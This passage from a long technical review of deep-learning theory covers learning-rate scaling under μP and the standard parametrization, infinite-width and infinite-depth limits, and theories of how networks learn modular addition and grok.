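$$\text{best learning rate} \propto (\text{parameters})^{-0.22}\,(\text{training tokens})^{-0.35}.$$

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the best learning rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. Depth grew in proportion to width in these models, so the number of parameters grew roughly as the cube of the width $N$. At fixed data, the best rate therefore fell as about $N^{-0.67}$. This decline is slower than the $N^{-1}$ stability limit from infinite-width theory, although the fit mixes the effects of width and depth.

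### Why the standard parametrization still learns features

According to infinite-width theory, a network of width $N$ with standard settings approaches a kernel limit if its learning rate is of order $1/N$, and its output diverges if the rate is any larger. In practice, wide networks train well at much larger rates. Haas and colleagues found that the theory had not accounted for the loss function.

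Take a network with several hidden layers, trained by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of order $N^{-c}$. The activations have order one and the output weights have size $N^{-1/2}$. One step on the output weights changes the output by the learning rate times a sum of $N$ squared activations, or about $N^{1-c}$. A neuron in a later hidden layer also sums over $N$ inputs, but the error signal that reaches it carries a factor of $N^{-1/2}$ from the output weights, so its preactivation moves by $N^{1/2-c}$. The first hidden layer has a fixed number of inputs and moves by only $N^{-1/2-c}$. At width 10,000, with constants set to one:

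| Exponent $c$ | Output shift | Later hidden layers | First hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 3/4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |

With a squared-error loss, an output that is off by 100 produces an update 100 times larger than one that is off by 1, and training diverges. Language models use the cross-entropy loss instead. A function turns their raw outputs, called *logits*, into probabilities, and the error signal for each candidate token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. This signal never exceeds 1 in size, so a logit of 100 makes the model extremely confident but does not enlarge the next update.

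Haas and colleagues proved that with cross-entropy, the logits grow with width while activations and gradients stay stable when $1/2 \le c < 1$. They call this controlled divergence. At $c = 1/2$ the later hidden layers learn features even at infinite width, and below $1/2$ the activations diverge too. Yang and Hu's dichotomy still holds, because it covers only rules that keep the output finite. But the limit is odd, because the first layer stays frozen and the network memorizes a training example with total confidence after a single step.

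Under Adam, which most language models use, a learning rate of order $1/N$ is enough to move the later hidden layers by order one. The first layer still barely learns, and the logits grow because the initial output weights are too large once the representations move. The choice between frozen representations and unstable training therefore hardly applies to a transformer trained with Adam and cross-entropy.

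The experiments used fully connected networks up to width 16,384 and GPT-style transformers up to width 4,096, or 1.4 billion parameters. Under plain gradient descent with cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell as about $N^{-1/2}$ for both kinds of network. With squared error, it fell as $N^{-1}$ in fully connected networks. The best learning rate was often close to the largest stable one. Under Adam, the best rate fell as roughly $N^{-1}$ in deep fully connected networks but only as about $N^{-1/2}$ in transformers. When Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scale parameters from the transformers' normalization layers, the exponent moved toward $-1$. The calculation predicts the exponents for plain gradient descent well, but the account of transformers under Adam looks more like an explanation after the fact.

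Two further checks support the role of the loss. On CIFAR-10, weight updates changed the later hidden layers by the same amount at every width and changed the first layer less in wider networks, as the calculation predicts. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error reduced accuracy much more under the standard parametrization than under μP, which does not need the protection that cross-entropy provides.

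Everett and colleagues had suggested a rival explanation in 2024, that weight updates and activations lose their alignment over a long run, so their products grow more slowly with width than the theory assumes. Haas and colleagues measured the alignment over about 2,000 batches of transformer training and found that it declined in places but hardly depended on width. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, still count full alignment among μP's unrealistic assumptions, because real alignment starts low and never becomes complete. These findings can both be right, because a scaling exponent requires only that the alignment be about the same fraction of full alignment at every width.

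### Measured movement in pretraining

Zhou and colleagues directly measured how far parts of mixture-of-experts models moved from their initial values during training. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. At several widths, they tracked the word embeddings, the output logits, and the attention logits, which determine how much one token draws on another. None of these movements grew sharply with width under the standard parametrization, and the trends looked much like those under μP. The models normalized their attention queries and keys, a recent addition called QK-Norm. When Zhou and colleagues left this step out of the calculation, the attention logits did grow with width, as the original work on μP tuning had reported. Normalization therefore now prevents some of the growth that theorists recommended μP to prevent. The movements also depended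 more on the amount of training data than on model size.

They also argue that all modules learn features equally well, because the weight updates had a typical size of about 0.2 in every layer. This is weaker evidence because Adam rescales updates to a similar size in every layer, and the same change per weight changes the output of a neuron with 10,000 inputs much more than that of a neuron with ten.

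An intervention gives better evidence of whether the movement is useful. Kalra and Barkeshli froze the embedding layer of a transformer at its random initial values. This hurt training under both parametrizations, and the later layers did not make up for it. The harm was much greater under μP, where the embeddings would otherwise have moved further.

Lauditi and colleagues had already found that training on web text changes the whole spectrum of a language model's weight matrices. Given all this evidence, pretraining is hard to describe as lazy, whichever scaling rule the developer chose.

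### Fine-tuning can be nearly linear

A network that was rich in pretraining can be nearly linear in fine-tuning, because the linear approximation depends on how far the weights have to travel. The linear network with a single input, used earlier for the mean-field limit, shows this. With richness multiplier 1, learning the target $y = x$ raises its tangent kernel from 2 to 2.83. Suppose we then fine-tune it on a slightly different target:

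| Fine-tuning target | Kernel before | Kernel after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 1.1x$ | 2.83 | 2.97 | 5% |
| $y = 10x$ | 2.83 | 20.1 | 610% |

Both rows have the same width and scaling rule, but only the small adjustment is close to kernel regression with the kernel that pretraining produced.

Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that language models fine-tune in a nearly linear regime. That is plausible for a short run on a task the model can almost do already, which resembles the first row, but it doesn't mean that all later training is nearly linear. Long reinforcement learning that teaches a model new skills could resemble the second row, and only a measurement on such a run would settle whether it does.

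### Width to infinity, with data that keeps growing

The theorems behind the feature-learning limits assume that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. In real training, the number of steps is large compared with the width. GPT-3 was trained on about 24 million tokens for each dimension of its hidden state. Zhou and colleagues trained their largest model, with 12 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in batches of 4 million. Even counting each batch as one step, that is 125,000 steps, ten times GPT-3's width.

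Widening a language model takes it further from the fixed-data limit, as measured by training steps per dimension. A common recipe uses 20 training tokens per parameter. At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as $N^2$, so the number of tokens does too, and Kalra and Barkeshli point out that the number of steps then also grows as $N^2$. Their largest models had a width of 2,048 and about a billion parameters. Under this recipe, such a model would train on 20 billion tokens, or 20,000 steps of a million tokens each, which is about 10 steps per dimension. A model ten times as wide would train on 2 trillion tokens, with about 100 steps per dimension. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps but not the number of tokens.

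The order of the limits also matters. In linear regression on random features, the model fits every training example exactly if the number of features goes to infinity first, but it generally cannot if the number of examples does. When both grow together, the error depends on their ratio. Simon and colleagues point out that an infinitely large neural network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so an infinite-width limit with fixed data cannot explain why loss falls predictably with model size. They expect that a theory of this pattern will need width and data to grow together. Such joint limits exist mainly for simple models and random data.

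A transformer also has more than one width, so "an infinitely wide transformer" can refer to several different limits. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) analyzed feature-learning limits in which the size of each attention head, the number of heads or the depth goes to infinity, and found that these limits have different statistical descriptions. Kalra and Barkeshli widened their models by adding heads of 64 dimensions each, which corresponds to only one of these limits. In mixture-of-experts layers, the number of experts, their size and the share active for each token can also vary.

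Weight decay adds a further complication over long runs. Each step of AdamW, the usual version of Adam, shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. Zhou and colleagues used a strength of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0003, one of the values in their search, 125,000 steps leave

$$e^{-0.0003\,\times\,0.1\,\times\,125{,}000} = e^{-3.75} \approx 2\%$$

of the original random weights. Dynamical mean-field theory represents those weights by Gaussian terms that act on every neuron throughout training. By the end of a run like this, they would have almost disappeared. The solution that Lauditi and colleagues found for networks that have settled under weight decay may be a better starting point, although language models normally stop before they settle.

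How weight decay should change with width is also an open question. The usual μP rule keeps the product of learning rate and decay strength constant, so a model's weights average over the same number of recent steps at every width. If the total number of steps grows as $N^2$, those recent steps make up a shrinking fraction of training. Loss curves from language models of different sizes collapsed onto each other only when that fraction was constant. Kalra and Barkeshli tried keeping it constant by making the product fall as $1/N^2$. The best learning rate then drifted less, but the shape of the loss around it still changed with width.

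### Two ways to take depth to infinity

For a transformer's residual stream to stay finite as the number of blocks $L$ grows, each block's contribution needs a multiplier that shrinks with depth. Theorists have studied $1/\sqrt L$ and $1/L$, and simple addition shows how the two differ. Before training, the blocks' contributions are random and partly cancel, so $L$ of them add up to about $\sqrt L$ times one. Changes learned during training can all point the same way, so $L$ of them add up to $L$ times one. If the total learned change is to have order one, the sizes must be as follows:

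| Multiplier | Total random contribution | Learned change inside each block | Residual stream in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt L$ | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt L$ | a random walk through the layers |
| $1/L$ | order $1/\sqrt L$ | order 1 | a smooth path through the layers |

Under the $1/\sqrt L$ rule, the network as a whole can learn features (the rich regime), but each block changes so little that it is nearly linear in its own weights (the lazy regime). The $1/L$ rule lets every block change fully. CompleteP, an extension of μP by Dey and colleagues (2025), uses the $1/L$ rule and adds scalings for weight decay. Chickering and colleagues derive the same depth rule by requiring that every trainable matrix and its updates keep the right size.

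According to Simon and colleagues, transformers trained under the two rules converge to qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more. This complicates any single theory of representations in deep networks, because two models with the same width, depth and data could still approximate different infinite networks.

The $1/\sqrt L$ limit has the more detailed proof, though for a simple architecture. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) studies residual networks whose blocks each contain a single layer. Such proofs are hard because using each weight matrix in both the forward and backward passes creates a correlation that persists at infinite width. Yao and colleagues show that this correlation contributes about $1/L^2$ per layer, against $1/L$ for ordinary learning, so its total effect vanishes as depth grows.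 They checked this on CIFAR-10 by giving the backward pass an independently drawn copy of the initial weights. At width 128 and moderate depth, these altered networks trained almost exactly like normal ones. The infinitely deep network is thus simpler than one of fixed depth, at least for these blocks. The theorem does not cover transformers, whose attention and feed-forward blocks each contain several matrices.

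### How well learning rates transfer

Developers use μP mainly to save money by tuning the learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one. This often works, but less automatically than the theory suggests.

Blake and colleagues reproduced the strong transfer that the original work on μP tuning had reported for language models, using that work's setup of a constant learning rate and many passes over the same data. In a standard Llama-style setup, however, the best learning rate changed with width. Transfer returned when they removed the trainable parameters from the normalization layers and made weight decay independent of the learning rate. The need to remove those parameters fits with Haas and colleagues' finding that trainable normalization parameters alter how the best learning rate scales.

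Kalra and Barkeshli tested which parts of μP account for its advantage over the standard parametrization. Under AdamW, the two differ in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial variance of the output weights, and a factor in attention. They trained GPT-style models with all sixteen combinations of these settings, at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 10,000 steps each. The embedding layer's learning rate explained most of the advantage. This layer looks up one vector per token without summing, so a learning rate that shrinks as $1/N$, which suits the hidden matrices, is far too small for it. Using μP's embedding learning rate in the standard parametrization made it transfer about as well as μP and removed its instabilities. Using the standard embedding learning rate in μP brought the instabilities back. Slowing only the embeddings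 early in a μP run left a loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2 at the end. Each configuration had only one random seed, so small differences between combinations mean little.

Researchers still disagree about how the embedding learning rate should scale with the width $N$. Blake and colleagues got better transfer when it fell as $1/\sqrt N$, which is between the two rules that Kalra and Barkeshli compared.

At larger scale, Zhou and colleagues found that a single fitted learning rate worked better than μP for mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. After a further 100 billion tokens of high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the single rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 42.2% for the μP version. Searching for separate learning rates for the embeddings, output layer, router and hidden layers improved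 the loss by at most 0.01.

That last result does not necessarily conflict with the importance of the embedding layer, because the two studies measure different things. Kalra and Barkeshli found the standard parametrization only slightly worse than μP in its projected final loss. Its main weakness was erratic loss curves, which make extrapolation from small models unreliable. Zhou and colleagues avoided much of that problem by fitting the learning rate on models close in size to the target, and their models had QK-Norm. Their comparison also tests several transfer rules at once, because the target models trained for longer than the small model used for tuning, and the larger target was also deeper. The comparison is good evidence that μP is not necessary for training at this scale, but does not show that the width rule fails.

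### Why transfer is weak evidence about representations

Even in theory, finding the same best learning rate at every width does not imply that the networks learn the same features. Transfer across widths requires only that the loss, as a function of the learning rate, converges as width grows, and this also happens in the kernel limit. For the two training inputs 30 degrees apart used earlier, the tangent kernel has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. One step of gradient descent at rate $\eta$ multiplies the two error components by $1-1.8\eta$ and $1-0.2\eta$. For a long run, the best rate minimizes the larger of these factors in absolute value, which gives $\eta = 1$. This rate is the same at every large width, although the networks' representations do not change during training.

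Experiments have separated the two in both directions. The usual test of a μP implementation is the *coordinate check*, which measures whether activations stay the same size across widths during the first few training steps. Seo and colleagues applied it to hybrid models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. Every scaling rule they tried failed the check. Plain μP transferred anyway: in all seven architectures, the best learning rate was 1.0 at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. A more specialized rule, which theorists had derived for state-space layers, drifted. (The search was coarse, with steps of about a factor of three, and a finer one found a broad basin between 0.5 and 1.5.)

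Chickering and colleagues studied models with grouped-query attention, the design used in Llama 3 and Qwen3, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The original μP passed the coordinate check in these models, but the best learning rate still changed with the number of query heads sharing each set. The check missed the problem because a layer's activations can change by the right amount even when its own weights change too little, as long as its inputs change. A stricter check on the weight matrices themselves revealed the problem.

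Transfer can also depend on the dataset. After extensive tests on transformers, Everett and colleagues recommended combining standard initial weights with μP's learning rates for each layer. But Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate under this rule fell with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Networks with very different hidden layers can have the same optimal learning rate. Learning-rate transfer therefore gives some information about the size of updates and the stability of training, but it is not enough to determine the geometry of representations, let alone the distribution of neurons. Those have to be measured from the activations.

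### Whether the question makes sense

Vaintrob and Greenspan go further in the introduction to their series, saying that the question of whether real models are in the mean-field or the Gaussian-process regime "doesn't make sense". The distinction applies to infinitely wide networks, and the theorems that guarantee one regime or the other hold only at widths that are enormous compared with the training data. No real model is close to that wide. In their view, one can instead ask which limit a particular phenomenon resembles. They describe learning to read MNIST digits as similar to a Gaussian process, and the circuits for modular addition as a mean-field phenomenon.

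Simon and colleagues' Discretization Hypothesis supports the opposing view. If it is true, a model approximates a particular infinite network, and there is good reason to try to identify that network. Atanasov and colleagues cite the agreement between μP networks of different widths as evidence that an infinite-width limit of this kind describes real models.

Vaintrob is right that a single model's width and weights do not determine an infinite-width limit, because the same finite network can belong to one family that becomes lazy as it widens and to another that stays rich. But anyone with access to the model's training checkpoints can still measure how far its representations moved, without referring to any limit, and in pretraining they move a great deal.

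The evidence for the Discretization Hypothesis is also narrower than the hypothesis, because it comes mostly from training runs of fixed length and the agreement weakened on web text. If large language models approximate an infinite network, it is probably one whose data grows with its width. Until theorists solve such a limit for transformers, nobody can compare its predicted representations with those of a trained model.

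## Modular addition: a limit that predicts what neurons compute

Researchers know in detail what the neurons of a trained network compute on one small arithmetic task, modular addition, and theorists have also solved a feature-learning limit for it. The task is to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and keep the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 4 comes between 3 and 5. It scores each of the $p$ possible answers $c$ and picks the one with the highest score.

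In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for $p = 113$. The transformers soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

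### Adding numbers by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the transformer places the numbers on circles. For a frequency $k$, let $\omega = 2\pi k/p$. The network represents $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, which are the coordinates of a point at angle $\omega a$, and then adds the two angles:

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b, \qquad \sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

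On the 12-hour clock with $k=1$, the number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The formulas give their sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The score for each answer $c$ is $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which equals 1 for the correct answer and 0.87 for its neighbours, 0 and 2.

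With $p = 113$ and a single frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the runner-up. Adding frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores, and replacing the scores with that sum lowered the test loss. Deleting the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved performance. Most neurons responded at a single frequency.

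Other networks use the same circles differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the *clock* and describe an alternative, the *pizza*, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. For some other pairs that add up to 1 it is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees, but doubling either angle gives 30 degrees. The resulting score is

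$$\big|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos\omega(a+b-c),$$

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 and 3 it is 0.26. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, it is zero and the method fails, so the network needs other frequencies to cover these pairs.

The clock method requires multiplication, which attention can supply, while the pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. With $p=59$, Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with constant attention behaved like the pizza method. For a single isolated circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved like the clock method, and changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one method to the other. Both kinds of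 network arrange the numbers in circles, so circular embeddings do not determine which method a network uses.

### Cosines in a two-layer network

A two-layer network can do the same arithmetic if its neurons square their inputs. Let neuron $i$ have a weight $u_{ia}$ for each value of the first number, $v_{ib}$ for each value of the second and $z_{ic}$ for each answer. The score for $c$ is

$$f_c(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^N z_{ic}\,(u_{ia}+v_{ib})^2.$$

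Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task exactly. Each neuron has one frequency and two phases, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$u_a = \cos(\omega a+\alpha), \qquad v_b = \cos(\omega b+\beta), \qquad z_c = \cos(\omega c+\alpha+\beta).$$

Squaring the sum produces the product $2u_av_b$, which contains $\cos(\omega(a+b)+\alpha+\beta)$. Multiplying by $z_c$ gives $\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ plus terms that depend on the phases. With many neurons and random phases, those terms cancel, as *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) explains, leaving the clock algorithm's score. If every neuron had $\alpha=\beta$, a factor of $\cos^2\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}$ would remain and the network would behave more like the pizza algorithm.

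*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that trained two-layer networks learn qualitatively similar periodic weights, and *Assign and Add* (2026) shows one neuron in a trained transformer that matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly. However, in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues say that in their experience gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution. The evidence that trained networks learn periodic weights is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn Gromov's exact weights.

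### A self-consistent equation for one neuron's weights

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive the distribution of neurons in this network instead of constructing a solution by hand. They train the network on a squared-error loss with weight decay, using gradient descent with added random noise, until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The weights are then a sample from a Bayesian posterior, in which weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ sets how closely the network has to fit the data. The theory has no time variable, so it describes only the end of training.

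In the mean-field limit, the neurons are independent of one another once the average remaining error $e_c(a,b)$ is known. Let the output weights have prior variance $\tau^2/N$. Averaging over them leaves a probability for a neuron's input weights:

$$\rho(u,v) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\big(|u|^2+|v|^2\big) + \frac{\tau^2}{2N\sigma^4}\sum_c C_c^2\Big), \qquad C_c = \sum_{a,b} e_c(a,b)\,(u_a+v_b)^2.$$

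The first term favours small weights, and the second favours neurons whose activation correlates with the remaining error. This distribution determines the average feature kernel, and kernel regression with that kernel gives the average output and therefore the error. Because the distribution itself depends on that error, the solution has to be self-consistent. Theorists call this the *adaptive-kernel* method because the kernel adjusts to the target.

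For modular addition, symmetry reduces the unknown error to a single number. Rubin and colleagues train on all $p^2$ pairs, with $p$ prime. Shifting $a$ or $b$ by a constant then only shifts the answers, and multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero factor only exchanges frequencies. These two symmetries force the error to be a fixed fraction $r$ of the target. The squares $u_a^2$ and $v_b^2$ contribute equally to every answer and drop out, so apart from a constant,

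$$C_c = 2r\sum_a u_a\,v_{c-a}.$$

This sum is a convolution, and the Fourier transform turns a convolution into a product. If $\hat u_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the strengths of frequency $k$ in the two sets of weights, the negative logarithm of the probability becomes

$$p\sum_k\Big[\tfrac12\big(|\hat u_k|^2+|\hat v_k|^2\big) - g\,|\hat u_k|^2|\hat v_k|^2\Big], \qquad g = \frac{2\tau^2p^2}{N\sigma^4}\,r^2.$$

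Each frequency has its own term, and a neuron gains from a frequency only if both its inputs contain that frequency. The negative part would dominate at large weights, so Rubin and colleagues add a sixth-order penalty of strength $\gamma$ to keep the weights finite.

### Before, during and after the transition

When the two strengths are equal, with $A = |\hat u_k|^2 = |\hat v_k|^2$, the cost of a frequency is

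$$S(A) = p\big(A - gA^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{3}A^3\big).$$

One minimum is always at $A=0$, where the weights contain only random noise at that frequency. If $g$ is large enough, there is a second minimum at a positive $A$, where the weights contain a cosine of definite size and arbitrary phase. For $\gamma=3$ and $p=401$, the two compare as follows:

| $g$ | Position of the second minimum | Its probability relative to $A=0$ |
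|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | does not exist | – |
| 1.9 | 0.89 | $2\times10^{-16}$ |
| 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.01 | 1.01 | 57 |

The cosine appears at nearly full size rather than growing gradually out of the noise, and its probability rises from negligible to dominant within a narrow range of $g$. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and the standard example is vapour condensing.

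Before the transition, the network behaves like a Gaussian process. At the transition, some neurons acquire cosines, which reduces the error fraction $r$ and therefore $g$. If too many neurons switched, $g$ would fall below its critical value and cosines would become improbable again. Over a range of noise levels, therefore, only some neurons have cosines, just enough to hold $g$ at the critical value, much as droplets and vapour coexist during condensation. At still lower noise, the minimum at zero becomes negligible.

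Less noise, a larger $p$ or a larger prior variance for the output weights raises $g$ and favours cosines. Widening the network lowers $g$, so features survive in the limit only if the other settings change with the width.

Rubin and colleagues solved the equation numerically for $N=1{,}000$ and $p=401$. The mixed phase began at $\sigma^2\approx0.227$ and ended at about 0.175, and the error fell by 30% in between. A simple estimate gives nearly the same fall, 23%. It holds $g$ fixed, and since $g$ is proportional to $r^2/\sigma^4$, $r$ must then be proportional to $\sigma^2$.

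### How complete the neuron-level account is

The paper supports a weaker claim than the one Vaintrob and Greenspan make about this result. They describe it as a complete explanation of what each neuron does, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision", and say it also predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking happens.

For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues compare their solution with experiments only qualitatively, observing that neurons near the second minimum have the cosine weights that Gromov described. They make a quantitative comparison on a different task, in which networks with an S-shaped activation function learn a mostly linear target with a small cubic part. They trained 200 such networks of width 700 on 3,000 examples with 150 inputs each. Histograms of the neurons' weights along the target direction agreed well with the theory up to the transition,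 though finite-size differences were visible near it. The agreement improved as they scaled up the network and the data together.

The modular calculation also cannot predict how generalization depends on the fraction of pairs used for training, because it uses all of them. This leaves no unseen pairs on which generalization could be delayed. Rubin and colleagues do show delayed generalization for the cubic task, in networks trained on 600 examples. Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 brought on the transition, and in the narrowest networks the test loss dropped sharply late in training.

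Each frequency has a separate term, including in the added penalty, so the frequencies in a neuron switch on independently. Taken literally, the formula therefore predicts that a typical neuron in the final phase contains nearly all 200 frequencies at once, whereas trained neurons mostly have one. Rubin and colleagues chose the penalty to keep the frequencies separate. Using an approximation, they report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty on the individual weights.

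The theory still goes further than the others covered so far. It predicts a distribution of neurons that changes form sharply, and its cosines with independent phases are the components of the clock mechanism. The output weights do not appear in the final formula, but their average for a given neuron is proportional to $C_c$, which has the phase $\alpha+\beta$ that the mechanism requires.

### Why a kernel needs a large share of all pairs

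In the Gaussian-process limit, the similarity of two pairs depends only on whether they share a first number or a second number. The pair (3, 5) is as similar to (3, 90) as to (3, 6), and it has nothing in common with (4, 4), although 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 are equal. The kernel therefore gives the same eigenvalue to all $(p-1)^2$ patterns that depend jointly on both numbers. The addition table lies among these patterns, so Rubin and colleagues conclude that learning it takes on the order of $p^2$ examples, essentially the whole table.

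Mohamadi and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers any kernel method that is unaffected when the possible values of $a$, of $b$ and of the answer are arbitrarily renamed. As with the products of random signs, a kernel chosen in advance cannot suit all the tables that renaming produces. If such a method is trained on less than a certain constant fraction of the pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The theorem does not bound the number of wrong answers, since a poor fit can still give the correct answer the highest score.

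Ordinary gradient descent from random weights is also unaffected by renaming, but it can do better because it learns its features from the labels. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a two-layer quadratic network generalizes from about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if it fits them with a large margin relative to its largest weight. The required fraction of the table then falls as $p^{-1/3}$, so it halves when $p$ grows eightfold. They show that such networks exist, but do not prove that gradient descent always finds one. In their experiments, gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight generalized as the theory predicts.

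### Grokking as a change from lazy to rich training

The gap between kernels and feature learning may explain the delay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the training data as a kernel method would and learns useful features only later. They expect grokking when the initial neural tangent kernel is poorly suited to the target, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually but not immediately. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes the two stages formally, as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift toward the rich one.

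Mohamadi and colleagues found this pattern in two-layer networks trained on modular addition. The tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed greatly. When the initial weights were much smaller, the network could not fit the data without learning features, so the delay disappeared, but training was slower.

The evidence is weaker for transformers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers on the same task and found that the models' features changed throughout training. They also question using the richness multiplier to control laziness. The usual learning-rate adjustment keeps weight updates comparable in size for plain gradient descent with squared error, but not for AdamW with cross-entropy, where changing the multiplier also changes the step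 size.

Nanda and colleagues' measurements also point to gradual change. The circuit for adding angles grew steadily while test accuracy was still low, and the sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without regularization such as weight decay, but Gromov's two-layer networks did.

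Rubin and colleagues' phase transition concerns how the end state depends on noise, data and width, whereas Kumar and colleagues describe how one network changes over time. The two are therefore not rival explanations of the delay.

### Other derivations of the same cosines

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the cosines without an infinite-width limit. The *margin* is the smallest gap, across input pairs, between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. When a network minimizes cross-entropy plus a very weak penalty on the weights, its margin approaches the largest possible for its total weight size. The paper proves that in a quadratic network with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, trained on all pairs, every neuron in a maximum-margin solution has a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.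 *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit weights, which are cosines whose phases add up as in Gromov's solution.

A neuron has only one frequency here because its usefulness at frequency $k$ is proportional to the product $|\hat u_k||\hat v_k||\hat z_k|$. Splitting its weights equally between two frequencies divides each of the three factors by $\sqrt2$, so the two products add up to only $2/(\sqrt2)^3 \approx 0.71$ of the original. Rubin and colleagues' formula contains a similar product, but their penalty treats each frequency separately, so more weight at one frequency does not require less at another.

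The theorem matches individual neurons better than the mean-field calculation does, but for $p=113$ it predicts that the network uses all 56 frequencies, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. The architectures differ, so this does not contradict the theorem. The theorem also describes the best possible solution and does not explain how training reaches it.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* does follow training, in the limit of very small initial weights. Neurons stay almost inactive while their weights turn toward the most useful direction, and then they grow quickly. This direction is again a cosine at a single frequency. Six neurons can fit one frequency's part of the target completely, and the remaining neurons then start fitting another. The theory allows encodings of the numbers in which some frequencies are stronger than others, and predicts that the network learns the strongest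 first, as an 18-neuron network with $p=20$ did. With the usual encoding of numbers as arbitrary symbols, all frequencies are equally strong, so the random initial weights determine which the network learns first.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the dominant Fourier modes of the weights from statistics of the training pairs. It argues that some analyses presuppose what they should explain by writing the weights as Fourier modes from the start. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the final stages of grokking to weight decay, which prunes unneeded frequencies.

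### What the symmetry contributes

These derivations predict cosines from different assumptions, so the prediction is robust but is weak evidence for any one theory. The cosines come mostly from the task, whose shift symmetry alone makes every Fourier mode an eigenvector of the feature kernel at any width and noise level, even before the transition. The adaptive-kernel method also predicts under what conditions neurons specialize in these modes, and how strongly.

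Symmetry also makes the equations solvable, because it reduces the error to the single number $r$. Without it, every combination of input pair and answer would have its own unknown error. Morwani and colleagues extend their method to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the reorderings of a list. The predicted features again come from the symmetry. They are the group's irreducible representations, which take the place of the cosines used for addition.

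Ordinary text has no known symmetry of this kind. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites evidence of Fourier features in pretrained language models that do arithmetic, so the result may carry over to that narrow ability. To predict most of what a language model represents, theorists would need a method that does not depend on an exact solution.

### Predicting sample sizes without solving the equations

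Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, propose such a method, which gives only the scaling of the answer. They ask how likely a network with random weights from the Bayesian prior is to produce an output resembling the target by chance. If this probability is $e^{-E}$, training needs a number of examples at least proportional to $E$, because each example can raise the odds by only a limited factor.

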